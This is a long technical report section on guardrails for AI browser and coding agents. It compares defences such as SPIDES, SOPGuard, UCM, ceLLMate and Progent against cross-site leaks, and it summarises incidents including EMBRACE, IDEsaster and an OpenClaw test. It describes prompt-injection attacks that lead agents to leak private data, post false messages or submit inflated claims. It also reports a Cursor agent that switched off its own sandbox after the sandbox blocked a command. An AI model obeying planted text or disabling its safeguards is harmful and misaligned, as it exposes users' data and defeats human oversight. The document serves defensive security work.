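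The best argument for this approach is that people accept imperfect protection elsewhere. Banks don't prevent all fraud, and email filters don't stop every scam. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 also shows that training can still considerably reduce how often a model obeys hostile text. If hard limits stop an agent from acting across a user's accounts, it can't do much of the work people want from it.

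Critics doubt that more testing and training can fix the underlying problem. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that the technology is "still probabilistic, opaque, and easy to steer in subtle ways". He wants much clearer boundaries on what these systems may do and whose instructions they should follow. Trail of Bits calls models' inability to separate data from instructions a fundamental limitation. On this view, a designer should assume that an attacker has fully deceived the model and ask what the agent could still do.

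The two sides agree more than their argument suggests. OpenAI also offers a logged-out mode, in which the agent has no access to the user's accounts, and a mode in which the user confirms sensitive actions. Chrome combines its critic and classifier with limits on which sites the agent can use. In practice, the two sides disagree about how much access an agent should have while its model can still be fooled.

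If a product carries out ten million tasks a day and one in every 10,000 contains hostile text, the agent faces 1,000 attacks a day. At a 1% success rate, ten of them work. Most users would probably accept that risk if each success produced a misleading summary of a web page, but ten a day is far too many if each one empties a mailbox or shares a company's files. A newly discovered attack that works on most users could also multiply the number before the vendor responds.

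The comparison with fraud is also weaker for agents that handle private data. A bank can refund a payment and limit the size of a transfer, but nobody can recall a stolen password or a leaked medical record. Banks train staff to spot fraud, but they also limit how much one deceived employee can pay out. The equivalent for an agent is to limit what it can do after an attack succeeds, for example by tracking where data came from and blocking its release to other sites.

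Those limits can't entirely replace the model's judgement. The employee's agent has to be able to submit expense claims, so a rule that lets it use the expense site also lets it claim 480 euros instead of 48. Code can cap the amount or stop the agent from sending the claim elsewhere. But unless the code can also check the figure against a trustworthy record, it won't catch a false claim within those limits, and the employee still has to rely on the model or check the form herself.

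## Controlling what passes from one website to another

To stop the expense agent from sending its user's data to the wrong site, code has to track where the data came from and check which site is about to receive it. Browsers already enforce a similar rule for scripts, but not for agents.

### A channel outside the same-origin policy

The same-origin policy allows a user to copy an address from an email and paste it into a shop's order form, because the user has chosen to share it. An agent can copy data this way automatically. Whatever it reads on one site stays in its conversation history, and it may type some of that into another site several steps later.

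Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that data can cross this way even without an attacker. They placed a page from one site, such as an insurance account, in a frame on a page from another, such as a GitHub discussion. Then they gave BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, an ordinary request, such as to summarise the whole page and write the summary in a text box on it. The agent copied data out of the frame in every run with all three models they tried. If the user then posted the summary, anyone reading the discussion could see the insurance details.

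This result is specific to frames. Wang and colleagues saw no such leaks when the agent visited the two sites one after the other and neither contained hostile text.

### What seven browsers let their agents reach

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven agentic browsers in late January and early February 2026. They put a page from one domain in a frame on a page from another. Each page named animals that a fictional Alice likes, and they asked each agent which animals she likes. If the answer included horses, which only the framed page mentioned, the agent must have read the frame. ChatGPT Atlas appears twice in the results because its Agent Mode, which operates web pages, has different access from its ordinary chat.

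| Browser | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into pages at the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary chat | No | Only through chat memory | Only by switching to Agent Mode |
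| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The first four agents can both read another site's frame and type into the page around it. An attacker who deceives one of them with hostile text can use that agent to move data between sites that the browser would otherwise keep apart.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this in full on Atlas in Agent Mode. The attacker could be the owner of a malicious page that frames another site, or someone who supplies a frame on a legitimate page, such as an advertiser. In both cases, the user asked only for a summary, and Atlas passed the other site's content to the attacker. The advertiser is the greater worry because sites with private data may show advertisements on their own pages, even though they often refuse to load inside other sites' frames or load there without the user's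 cookies.

OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection, and the paper records no fix. In Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet, the researchers found the same preconditions for an attack but no hostile text that worked. They tried only a simple instruction on a test page, which the agents refused, so the result is weak evidence of how these agents would respond to a determined attacker. In all four products, the separation between sites depends entirely on how well the model resists prompt injection.

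Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could also read passwords that the screen showed as dots. Claude for Chrome, an extension, could run its own JavaScript in any page or frame. Comet remembered animals from pages that the researchers had visited earlier and included them in a later answer. A memory like that could also carry false information from one site to another without a prompt injection. For example, a fake bank page might leave a wrong telephone number in the agent's memory, and the agent might give the user that number weeks later.

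Firefox had the most cautious design. When the user pressed a button to summarise a page, the browser sent the model the text of the main page and left out all frames, so the agent couldn't leak their contents. However, the agent also couldn't fill in a form or compare two tabs. The agents that could do the most useful work also had the weakest separation between sites.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend in their paper that users avoid agentic browsers for now. Their accompanying web page, updated in April 2026, is milder, advising caution, particularly with Claude for Chrome, and describing Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but more secure. Browsers' abilities change, so these judgements may already be out of date. Chrome, for example, gained the ability to type into pages during the tests.

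### How often agents carried data across

Wang and colleagues measured leaks of private data from one website to another with a benchmark called SOPBench. It pairs ten kinds of source site, including banks, email and pharmacies, with five destinations, for a total of 50 pairings. The destinations are X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Nearly all the pages were imitations containing invented data.

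In each run, the agent first did a task involving private data on the source site, then an ordinary task on the destination site, where an attacker had planted instructions. The attacker either owned the destination page or could post on it. The researchers counted a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted, so partial leaks didn't count.

The tests covered five browsers, which used six models in total. The three open-source browsers, VisualWebArena, SeeAct and BrowserOS, ran 100 times per pairing with each of three OpenAI models. Comet and Atlas had to be operated by hand, so they ran only three times per pairing.

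Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked it in 92 of 150. BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 had leak rates of 3% to 42% when the destination was Reddit, depending on the kind of data, and 81% to 100% when it was Google Forms. The Google Forms rates may be higher because forms exist to collect information, so entering private data in one looks less out of place. When the researchers used a second model to refine the attacks automatically, the Reddit rates rose to between 31% and 73%.

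All six models are now at least one generation old, and newer ones may resist planted text better. That wouldn't necessarily prevent the leaks from frames, which involved no planted text.

### SOPGuard: a label for every origin

Wang and colleagues' remedy, SOPGuard, is an addition to BrowserOS that records where the agent's data came from. It works in four steps:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with the page's origin as its label.
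2. When the agent produces new text, such as a summary or an average, the new text inherits the labels of everything the agent used to produce it.
3. When the agent is about to write into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels on the text with that page's origin.
4. If any label differs, SOPGuard pauses the action and asks the user.

The second step is the difficult one. SOPGuard asks the agent's own model which earlier pieces of data went into each new text, because labeling every new text with every site visited so far would mean interrupting the user constantly. The researchers compared the model's labels with those of human annotators, using data from two to ten sites. For GPT-5.4 and o3, the average overlap was at least 95.5%. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate.

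On SOPBench, SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to zero, with and without an attacker. It did not measurably change how many tasks BrowserOS completed, and it slowed runs by 2.07% to 5.79%. Attacks designed to mislead the labelling step succeeded slightly more often than ordinary ones.

SOPGuard is only partly a deterministic guardrail. Ordinary code compares the labels, but a model that has read the hostile page helps to assign them. If the model wrongly gives stolen data the destination's label, the code detects no mismatch. The protection also depends on users refusing transfers they didn't intend.

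An alternative is to scan the destination page for hostile text. Wang and colleagues tried five detectors, and none had both a low miss rate and a low false alarm rate. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the attacks on any destination, but it flagged 6% to 44% of harmless pages.

### From two models to labelled data

Another approach is to keep hostile text away from the model that makes decisions. In 2023, Willison proposed a *dual-model pattern*. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never receives untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content but can't call any tools. Its answers go into variables, and the privileged model receives only the variables' names.

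With this design, the expense agent's quarantined model would read a receipt and store the total under a name such as `amount_1`. The privileged model would then direct the form filler to put `amount_1` in the amount field. An instruction in the receipt couldn't make the quarantined model call tools, because it has none, but it could make the model store 480 euros instead of 48. The privileged model would then pass on the wrong amount without seeing it.

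Two systems from 2025, Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, combined this pattern with information-flow control. Both derive the agent's plan from trusted text and track labels on the data that moves through it. Zverev and colleagues explain that FIDES can take an email's labels from its headers. The sender determines whether the content is trustworthy, and the recipients are the people allowed to read it.

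This works well when each tool has a specific effect and returns data with known labels, but a browser meets neither condition. The effect of a click depends on what the agent clicks, and one shop page may contain the shop's own prices, a stranger's review and the user's saved card, all from the same origin.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (UCM) solves part of this problem. The site's operator marks the untrusted parts of each page, and the browser replaces them with placeholders before the agent sees the page. If the agent needs information hidden by a placeholder, it queries a quarantined model, which can return only a true-or-false value, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. None of these can carry a free-form instruction. On ten purpose-built websites, agents with UCM completed about as many tasks as undefended agents, at 1.05 to 1.84 times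 the cost.

The quarantined model's answers can still be false. Someone who posts an issue on a code-hosting site might get the model to report it as the critical one, and the agent would then act on the wrong issue. UCM also doesn't track private data, so it doesn't stop the agent from typing a card number into another site.

### One shop page, step by step

SPIDES, which Zverev and colleagues released in October 2026, adds the missing tracking. Each element of a page has a label that gives its *integrity*, either trusted or untrusted, and the list of readers allowed to see it. The site's operator writes the labels into the page's HTML. SPIDES accepts them only from origins on the user's list of trusted sites and treats everything from other origins as untrusted and public.

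The researchers illustrate this with a shop page for a pair of earphones:

| Element | Integrity | Permitted readers | What the agent sees at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product name and price, £79.00 | Trusted | Anyone | The text itself |
| Latest customer review | Untrusted | Anyone | `[var_2]` |
| Last digits of the saved card | Trusted | The user and the shop | `[var_3]` |

The agent's conversation also has a label, which starts as trusted and readable by anyone. SPIDES hides any element that would make this label stricter, so the agent sees the price but not the review or the card.

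The agent can use a hidden element in two ways. It can send the variable to a quarantined model, for example to summarise the review, and the summary comes back as another hidden variable. SPIDES can include that summary in the final reply to the user without the agent reading it. The agent can also reveal the element. Revealing the card digits limits the conversation's permitted readers to the user and the shop, while revealing the review makes the whole conversation untrusted. The conversation's label never becomes less strict later in the task.

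SPIDES applies one or two tests before each action. An action passes the *trusted action* test if neither the conversation nor the action's inputs contain untrusted data. It passes the *permitted flow* test if the receiving site is permitted to read both the conversation and the inputs. Clicking, navigating or submitting a form on a trusted site has to pass the trusted action test, because it might use the user's account. Typing without submitting and clicking on an untrusted site only have to pass either test. If an action fails, SPIDES asks the user to approve it. SPIDES always blocks tools that run arbitrary code.

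For the shop page, the rules have these results:

| What the agent has revealed | Place an order at the shop | Type the card digits into the shop's form | Type the card digits into an unrelated site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the price | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| The price and card digits | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| The price, card digits and review | Needs approval | Runs | Needs approval |

In the first row, the agent can still type the card digits because it can pass the hidden variable without reading its value. In the last row, the agent can still type the digits into the shop's form because the shop is allowed to read them. But the review may have influenced the agent, so it needs the user's approval to submit the form and place the order.

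The last column shows a gap in the protection. SPIDES lets the agent type the card digits into an unrelated site as long as it hasn't read anything untrusted. Zverev and colleagues chose this rule because, without an attacker, the transfer is probably part of what the user asked for. But the agent may also have made a mistake, and SPIDES won't necessarily prevent a leak if the agent copies private data between two trusted sites, as in Wang and colleagues' tests with frames.

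### SPIDES against SOPGuard and UCM

Zverev and colleagues compared the defences on MicroNet, a closed network of 28 imitation websites with 470 pages. They wrote 56 harmless tasks and 56 attacks. Half the attacks were designed to leak private data and half to cause an unwanted action. The attacker ran an entire website in 11 of the 56 attacks, posted on a trusted site in 29 and controlled a frame in 16.

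For 50 of the attacks, the test assumed that the main model would obey hostile text. As soon as such text reached the model, the researchers replaced its output with the tool calls the attacker wanted, and the defence had to stop those calls. The other six attacks supplied false data instead of instructions, and for these the researchers used the models' real output. They ran everything five times with each of five models, two from OpenAI and three from Anthropic.

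No attack succeeded against SPIDES. Between 53.2% and 73.2% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model, and between 4.6% and 6.8% succeeded against UCM. UCM stopped every attack that relied on instructions but failed to stop roughly half of those that relied on false data.

These percentages can't be compared with the success rates that AI companies publish, because the companies' tests measure how often a model obeys hostile text and this one measures what happens after it has obeyed. SOPGuard's figures also partly reflect its narrower purpose, since it doesn't try to stop unwanted purchases or leaks within a single site.

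The share of harmless tasks that each agent completed was as follows:

| Model | No defence | SOPGuard | UCM | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 93% | 68% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 86% | 43% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 90% | 56% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 66% | 58% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 58% | 49% | 67% |

SPIDES lowered the performance of the two GPT models and Sonnet 5 by 5 to 11 percentage points. Opus 5.5 performed better with SPIDES. Without it, the provider's safety filters blocked some of the model's replies because the task included login details or a phishing message, and SPIDES hid that material from the main model.

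Two cases from the benchmark show why an origin label isn't enough. In the first, the agent had to check a discount on a deals website against the regular price in a shopping search engine. This meant carrying a product's name from one site to the other, which is harmless. SOPGuard interrupted the user in all 25 runs, with 33 approval requests in total. SPIDES needed no approval in 21 of the runs and made nine requests in the other four.

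In the second case, the attacker was another user of the same social network, whose direct message led the agent to copy the victim's private recovery email address into the victim's public profile. The data never left the site, so SOPGuard made no request, and the address became public in all 25 runs. SPIDES blocked all 25. It let the agent type the address into the profile form, because the network was allowed to read it, but not click the save button.

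SPIDES succeeded here because saving was a separate step. It relies on sites doing nothing important while the user is only typing. On a profile page that saves each change automatically, the address could become public before there was a click for SPIDES to block.

### What SPIDES needs in return

SPIDES depends on website operators to label their pages. Zverev and colleagues compare this to the accessibility information that many sites already provide, and operators know which parts of their pages come from strangers. The UCM researchers needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to mark the untrusted parts of GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand. SPIDES also needs a list of permitted readers for private data, and the operator has to keep all the labels correct as the site changes. An element without a label inherits one from the element around it, or counts as trusted and public. If a developer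 adds a comment box and forgets to label it, the agent may therefore treat strangers' comments as trusted text.

A model could supply missing labels. The UCM researchers removed all the text from pages on the same three sites, so that it couldn't influence the labelling, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify the untrusted parts from the page structure. It missed none on Reddit, but missed parts made up 5.8% of the result on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. Those rates are low for a guess, but the guarantee holds only if every label is right, because an attacker needs just one unmasked place to write in.

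Users also have to maintain a list of trusted sites. If they leave a site off, SPIDES treats their private data there as public. If they add a dishonest site, its operator can label hostile text as trusted. SPIDES defines permitted readers by origin, so it can't distinguish between two people on the same site. It may let an agent send a private message to the wrong colleague, because the same site receives it either way.

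SPIDES works only with text snapshots of pages. Agents that rely on screenshots, or that have to read a chart or a scanned receipt, can't use it in its present form.

Hiding text also leaves some work unfinished, because an agent sometimes has to read a review or a message before it can decide what to do. Once it has read one, every later click on a trusted site needs approval, even one that only opens the next page. SPIDES averaged 1.84 approval requests per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. The test assumed that the user never approves a harmful request, which is unrealistic if the requests become routine. But when the researchers held all the defences to the same security standard and allowed at most eight approvals per task, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard or UCM with every model. The extra model calls roughly doubled the cost per task, from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42.

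### Chrome's limits on sites

Google's approach in Chrome doesn't require any work from website operators. As Parker describes it, the browser keeps two sets of origins for each task. The agent may read from *read-only origins*, and it may also click and type on *read-writable origins*. If a user wants to cook a recipe and order the ingredients, the recipe site could be read-only and the grocery shop read-writable.

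When the agent proposes a new site, a separate gating function checks whether it is relevant to the task. This function doesn't receive the content of web pages, so hostile text can't influence it directly. The browser doesn't pass the model any frame from an origin outside the approved sets. Chrome also limits the URLs the model generates to known public ones, because a made-up URL could contain private data.

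By December 2025, before the agent's public release, Google had built a simpler version of this design that tracked only the read-writable set. This may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found, a few weeks later, that Gemini could still read frames from other sites. They also point out that Google hasn't explained how the gating function judges relevance or how well it withstands malicious input.

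Even the full design limits only which sites the agent can read and write to during a task. The agent can still copy anything it has read into any site it is allowed to write to. The origin limits would therefore not stop the direct-message attack, since it began and ended on the same social network.

### ceLLMate's rules on requests

*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) limits what an agent can do on each site. The researchers first tried blocking an agent from opening a particular website, but the agent reached it anyway by searching for it and clicking on the result. Rules about clicks and keystrokes are unreliable because many sequences of actions can have the same effect.

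ceLLMate checks the HTTP requests that the browser sends to a website's servers. A click has no fixed meaning, but the request that places an order on a particular site usually has the same form every time. The site's operator publishes an *agent sitemap* that lists these requests and what each one does. The operator or another trusted party, such as a company's administrator, then writes rules about them, for example that the agent may place orders up to a certain amount.

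At the start of a task in ceLLMate, a model selects the rules that fit the user's request, and the user confirms them. The model sees only the request and the descriptions of the rules, not the web pages. The browser then refuses any listed action that the selected rules don't permit. ceLLMate can also count requests, so an agent with a $50 limit can't exceed it by placing two orders of $49.

The model chose the right rules in at least 94% of tasks for each type of website. It was less reliable with amounts and other details. On shopping tasks, the three models tested got both the rules and the details right 81% to 97% of the time.

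To test ceLLMate's enforcement, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent on GitLab. The scripts tried to delete projects, steal access keys and give an outsider access, among other things. The user's task was only to comment on an issue or vote for it, so the rules permitted none of these actions, and ceLLMate blocked all 12 scripts. It made page loading 7.25% slower with 100 entries in the sitemap and 15% slower with 300.

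The test did not include attacks that misuse a permitted action. If the rules allow comments, ceLLMate doesn't check what a comment says or whether hostile text influenced it, so an agent could post private data in a comment. ceLLMate also doesn't cover WebSocket connections, which some sites use for live updates. Like SPIDES, it relies on preparation by others. Meng and colleagues wrote their GitLab sitemap by hand, and ceLLMate doesn't protect against actions that a sitemap leaves out.

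### A fake receipt under each defence

Suppose the employee reads her mail on a website, and the operators of that site and of her employer's expense site have supplied whatever each defence needs. A stranger emails her a fake receipt for 480 euros, and the agent uses it in an expense claim.

| Defence | What happens |
|---|---|
| Chrome's origin limits | The agent can't take her data to an unrelated site, but both the mail site and the expense site are permitted, so the limits don't stop the claim |
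| ceLLMate | The browser blocks the claim only if it exceeds the limit in the rules |
| SOPGuard | She gets a request as soon as the agent copies the amount from the mail site to the expense site, just as she would for a genuine receipt |
| UCM | The receipt can't give the agent instructions, but the false amount passes without a request |
| SPIDES | She gets a request before the agent submits the claim, because the amount came from an untrusted email |

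SPIDES may also interrupt her earlier, when the agent types the amount, unless the mail site lists the expense site as a permitted reader. ceLLMate would protect her more if her employer set a low limit for meals, since the limit would apply even if she wasn't paying attention.

Of the five, only Chrome's limits come with a mainstream browser. The other four are research systems with public code, and three of them need labels or sitemaps that few websites provide. None of them would fully protect the receipts on her disk. For example, ceLLMate assumes that the agent can't open local files, but her agent's folder tool can rename and delete them.

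## Restricting what local tools may do

Protecting the files on the employee's disk requires restricting the folder tool itself, because it runs under her account and can open everything she can. No single restriction covers files, programs, websites and passwords, so a well-protected agent needs several.

### Six layers of limits

| Layer | What it stops | What remains possible | What it costs |
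|---|---|---|---|
| Folder scope | Reading or changing files outside a chosen folder | Damage inside the folder | The agent can't find a file saved elsewhere |
| Allowed commands | Running programs that are not on a list | Harmful use of a listed program | Work stops when the agent needs another program |
| Network limits | Contact with unlisted servers | Sending data to a listed server | The agent can't consult or download from new sites |
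| Operating-system sandbox | Access beyond set limits, by the tool or any program it starts | Harm within those limits | Setting it up takes time, and some programs fail inside it |
| Separate browser profile | Use of sessions in the user's ordinary browser | Use of any account she signs in to in the new profile | She has to sign in again or do without the account |
| Short-lived credentials | Use of a stolen key after it expires | Misuse before then | Someone has to renew the keys, and not every service supports them |

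All six can be deterministic guardrails, but only if ordinary code enforces them and the agent can't change that code or its settings. An instruction telling the model to stay in the receipts folder is a probabilistic guardrail, even if the product's settings page labels it a folder limit. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a program that separates the two kinds of guardrail. The model proposes an action, and the host application authorises it under a permission mode and records the decision, so that someone can later work out which call caused a problem. The paper doesn't claim a formal safety guarantee.

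The easiest improvement for the employee is to narrow the tool's folder access. She can move her bank statements out of the receipts folder and make the folder read-only. The tool also has to check where each path leads, because a shortcut inside the folder may point to a file outside it.

A list of allowed commands gives less protection than it appears to. A programmer's list would probably include a test runner, which executes whatever code the project contains. An operating-system sandbox removes much of this risk because the system applies the same limits to every program the tool starts.

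Sandboxes can be large. Willison compares Claude Cowork, which runs a container of several gigabytes on the user's machine, with Co-do, a web app that relies on the browser's own sandbox. A Co-do user selects one folder, and the browser allows only approved network calls. Willison found the two similar to use but complains that browser makers have barely documented the sandbox feature Co-do uses.

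Network limits work best when combined with limits on which folders the agent can read. If the agent can read only receipts and contact only the expense site, an attacker has little data to steal and few ways to receive it. Data can still leak through an allowed site if strangers can open accounts there, as they can on most code-hosting sites.

Trail of Bits blames inadequate isolation for the flaws it found in agentic browsers. If the employee used a separate browser profile for the agent and signed in there only to her mail and the expense site, her bank and social accounts would stay out of the agent's reach. The profile separates only cookies and browsing data, so it does not protect her files.

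Short-lived credentials with narrow permissions limit the damage after other defenses have failed. A key that expires in an hour and can only read one project is much less useful to an attacker than a permanent key to everything. Cursor's documentation advises developers to use keys with restricted permissions, according to Constantin, a security journalist.

### Files that another program acts on

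Restricting a tool to one folder is not enough if files in that folder can affect things outside it. They often can in integrated development environments (IDEs), the editors in which programmers write and run code. The security researcher Ari Marzouk showed this in December 2025 with a set of flaws he called IDEsaster.

Marzouk found more than 30 flaws in AI development tools in six months, 24 of which have CVE numbers, according to The Hacker News (2025). The affected products include Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot and Cline. *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* (Tom's Hardware) also names Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and reports that every product he tested was vulnerable. An attacker who could get the agent to read hostile text could steal data and, in some cases, run their own code on the programmer's machine.

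The common cause was that editors act on settings they read from files in the project folder, for example by starting a program that the settings name. Editors did this long before agents existed, and the risk was modest while programmers wrote the settings themselves. When vendors added agents that could edit project files, those agents could also change the settings. The agent stayed within its folder but caused harm through the editor, which had no such limit.

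Resilient Cyber, a podcast that interviewed Marzouk, traces the flaws to the base editor that many of these products share. This helps explain how one person could find similar problems in so many of them. A vendor's tests of its own agent might miss the problem, because the risky feature was in code it had inherited.

Sandboxes have the same weakness if a program outside the sandbox reads what the agent wrote inside it, according to *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026). An assessor should therefore ask which other programs read the agent's files, and whether any of them treat the files as settings or commands. The agent should need separate approval to write such files, although this is less convenient for programmers, who often want an agent to configure a project for them.

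### Browsers built into coding tools

Many coding tools now include a browser so that the agent can preview a web app or read documentation. On 29 October 2026, the company Forever Security published flaws in five of these browsers under the name EMBRACE. Zorz (2026), in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, describes three rules that an ordinary browser keeps because it treats every page as hostile:

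- A web page can't run commands on the computer.
- A local file open in the browser can't read the user's other files.
- Only the browser decides what the address bar shows.

The vendors had relaxed restrictions in their built-in browsers so that the AI could preview local projects or read what a tab displayed, and these changes broke one of the three rules in each product.

| Tool | What an attacker could do | Status on 30 October 2026 |
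|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Run a program after the user visited a page and pressed Enter once | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Show the user and the agent a false web address | Fixed on 13 October, in version 1.1.29 |
| OpenAI Codex | Read the user's files and send them out | Not fixed |
| VS Code | The same | Not fixed |
| Claude Desktop | The same | Unclear |

In the three file-reading cases, the attacker wrote a hostile project. While setting up the project, the assistant offered the user a link to a page in it, and the user had to click the link once for the attack to work. On the researchers' test machine, the page collected login keys, developer tokens and private documents.

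Codex had no folder limit for local pages. VS Code and Claude Desktop had one, but it didn't cover all the code a page could start. A folder limit has to apply to everything that runs on the page's behalf, which is a good reason to enforce it in the operating system rather than in the browser.

In the Cursor case, the sandbox blocked the attacker's command, but the agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again. Nothing in the hostile page told it to do this, and the agent was presumably trying to finish its task. A sandbox that an agent can turn off is a probabilistic guardrail, because it works only as long as the model leaves it on. Forever found that the attack's success depended on the model.

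Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, found no matching fix in the release notes for VS Code 1.144.0 or Codex 0.166.0, released on 28 and 29 October. OpenAI had not answered Forever's report of 27 July, but it told The Register, a technology news site, it knew of the problem and was working on a solution. Cursor released its fix without a security notice or a version number, so its users can't easily tell whether they have it. For projects from strangers, Cornelißen advises opening local pages in an ordinary browser, which restricts those pages much more.

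Forever sells monitoring for AI agents on company computers, so it gains if customers worry about those agents. In *ThisBash Escape*, a later report on Forever's website, Weizman argues that companies now need to govern AI agents as part of protecting their computers, and the same page offers a product demonstration. The vendors' responses still support most of the EMBRACE findings. Cursor fixed its flaw, GitHub found and fixed its own before Forever reported it, and OpenAI acknowledged the problem in Codex.

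### Whether trusting a folder excuses reading the disk

Microsoft declined Forever's report on VS Code because of Workspace Trust, a prompt where programmers say whether they trust a project folder. Anthropic gave the same reason for declining a report on Claude Desktop on 23 July. But it accepted an equivalent report that another company, Noma Security, filed a day later.

Microsoft's position has some logic. A trusted project may run code on the programmer's machine, for instance when the programmer builds or tests it, and that code can usually read the same files. On this view, a page in the project gains no access the project didn't already have.

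Forever's Gal Weizman replies that a coding assistant is useless in an untrusted folder, so everyone accepts the prompt to trust it and the prompt protects no one. Even a programmer who reads it carefully may be agreeing only to let the project run, not to let a page in it search the whole disk. VS Code's design also weakens Microsoft's case. It is meant to limit a project's pages to the project folder, although the limit doesn't work. There would be little point in that limit if trusting a project were meant to cover every file on the machine.

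Whoever is right, an assessor should count a trust prompt as no protection for files outside the project, because accepting it grants permission without restricting what happens afterwards. The assessor should look for a sandbox that still applies after the user has accepted.

### A web page that led to local files and false messages

Personal assistants, like programming tools, can combine a browser with access to the disk. Promptfoo, a company that makes software for testing AI systems, examined a local installation of one such assistant, OpenClaw. Kahadze's *OpenClaw at Work* describes a deliberately permissive setup in which one agent could browse the web, read and write local files, and send messages. The files were decoys, and the text messages, emails and social media posts went to test programs on the same machine.

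The attacker controlled only a web page. Across the tests, such pages led the agent to reveal which tools it had, read local documents, and write a new file containing exact passwords, a token and contact details. In one run, the agent also announced a fictitious security incident to two phone contacts, an email list and a social media account. The researchers confirmed these effects from the test programs' logs and the files on disk, because a model's account of what it did may be wrong.

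The test shows what a permissive setup makes possible, but not how likely it is. Kahadze reports one chain of events and gives no success rate, and the study did not compare models or approval settings. In the run with the false announcement, the user had asked the agent to open the page and complete a "status drill" there, which gave the agent more reason to follow the page's instructions than a request for only a summary would have.

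Different limits would have stopped different parts of the damage. Restricting the agent to its own folder would have prevented it from collecting passwords from files elsewhere. A network limit might not have stopped the false announcement, because the agent sent it through channels it was allowed to use. Stopping the announcement required either removing the messaging tools or asking the user before each message. Kahadze recommends asking the user first, separating browsing from sensitive actions, and keeping private files out of the agent's default reach. He also recommends monitoring the files an agent creates, since a colleague or another agent may later trust a false report it has saved.

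### Rules for each tool call

Folder and network limits usually stay the same from task to task. The employee's agent needs the expense form when she files a claim, but not when she asks it to find a message. A rule-based permission system can adjust to the task by checking each tool call and its inputs.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts an agent's tool calls with a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids a tool under certain conditions. Before a call runs, ordinary code compares it with the rules. Rules that forbid a call take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, by default the agent receives an error message and can continue with the rest of the task.

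For the expense agent, a policy might read as follows:

1. Allow reading files in the July receipts folder.
2. Allow reading emails from July.
3. Allow claims on the employer's expense site, up to 100 euros each.
4. Forbid sending email, and forbid renaming or deleting files.
5. Block everything else.

If hostile text persuaded the model to forward the inbox, Progent would block the call under the fourth rule. It would also block the claim of 480 euros for a 48-euro meal under the third rule, but only if the form tool takes the amount as a separate input. Progent can't yet check a click at a screen position, because the tool call doesn't show what the click will do.

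Writing a policy for every task would be tedious, so Progent has a language model write the first one from the user's request and the list of tools, before the model has read any untrusted content. But the rules may have to change later. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The agent learns only after opening the email that it has to summarise recent messages and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service. The request for wider permissions therefore comes from text that an attacker could also have written.

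Progent handles this by comparing the old and new policies with a solver, a program that checks logical conditions. A new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no calls that the old one blocked. Any other change needs approval. In the example, adding the Slack tool needs approval, but later restricting it to one recipient doesn't.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that handle banking, travel, chat and office work:

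| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| The first policy never changes | 2.5% |
| The policy changes, and Progent approves every expansion | 1.0% |
| A careful person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, and only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. Claude Sonnet 4, a more resistant model, also improved on AgentDojo, where its rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

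In the setting that produced the 1.0% result, protection against harmful policy expansions depended on the model that wrote the updates. That model had read the hostile text but usually didn't add the permissions the attacker needed. Progent's guarantee didn't provide this protection, because it only prevents the policy from expanding without approval, and the system approved every expansion. The 0% result assumes a reviewer with strong security awareness who never grants unlimited access to a sensitive tool.

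*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also warns that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile tool results may lead the update step to relax those policies. Progent compares policies, which makes such a change visible, but someone still has to refuse it.

Developers can build Progent into an agent with a few lines of code, or users can run it as an intermediary between an existing agent and its tools. Calls to tools built into the agent don't pass through the intermediary, so the agent could use a built-in command line to bypass every rule.

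### Rules for combinations of tools

Progent assumes that the tools are trustworthy and checks one call at a time. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, July 2026) also considers tools that contain harmful code and tools that are harmless alone but dangerous in combination. It examines each tool before anyone can use it, then checks each call against the current task and the calls before it.

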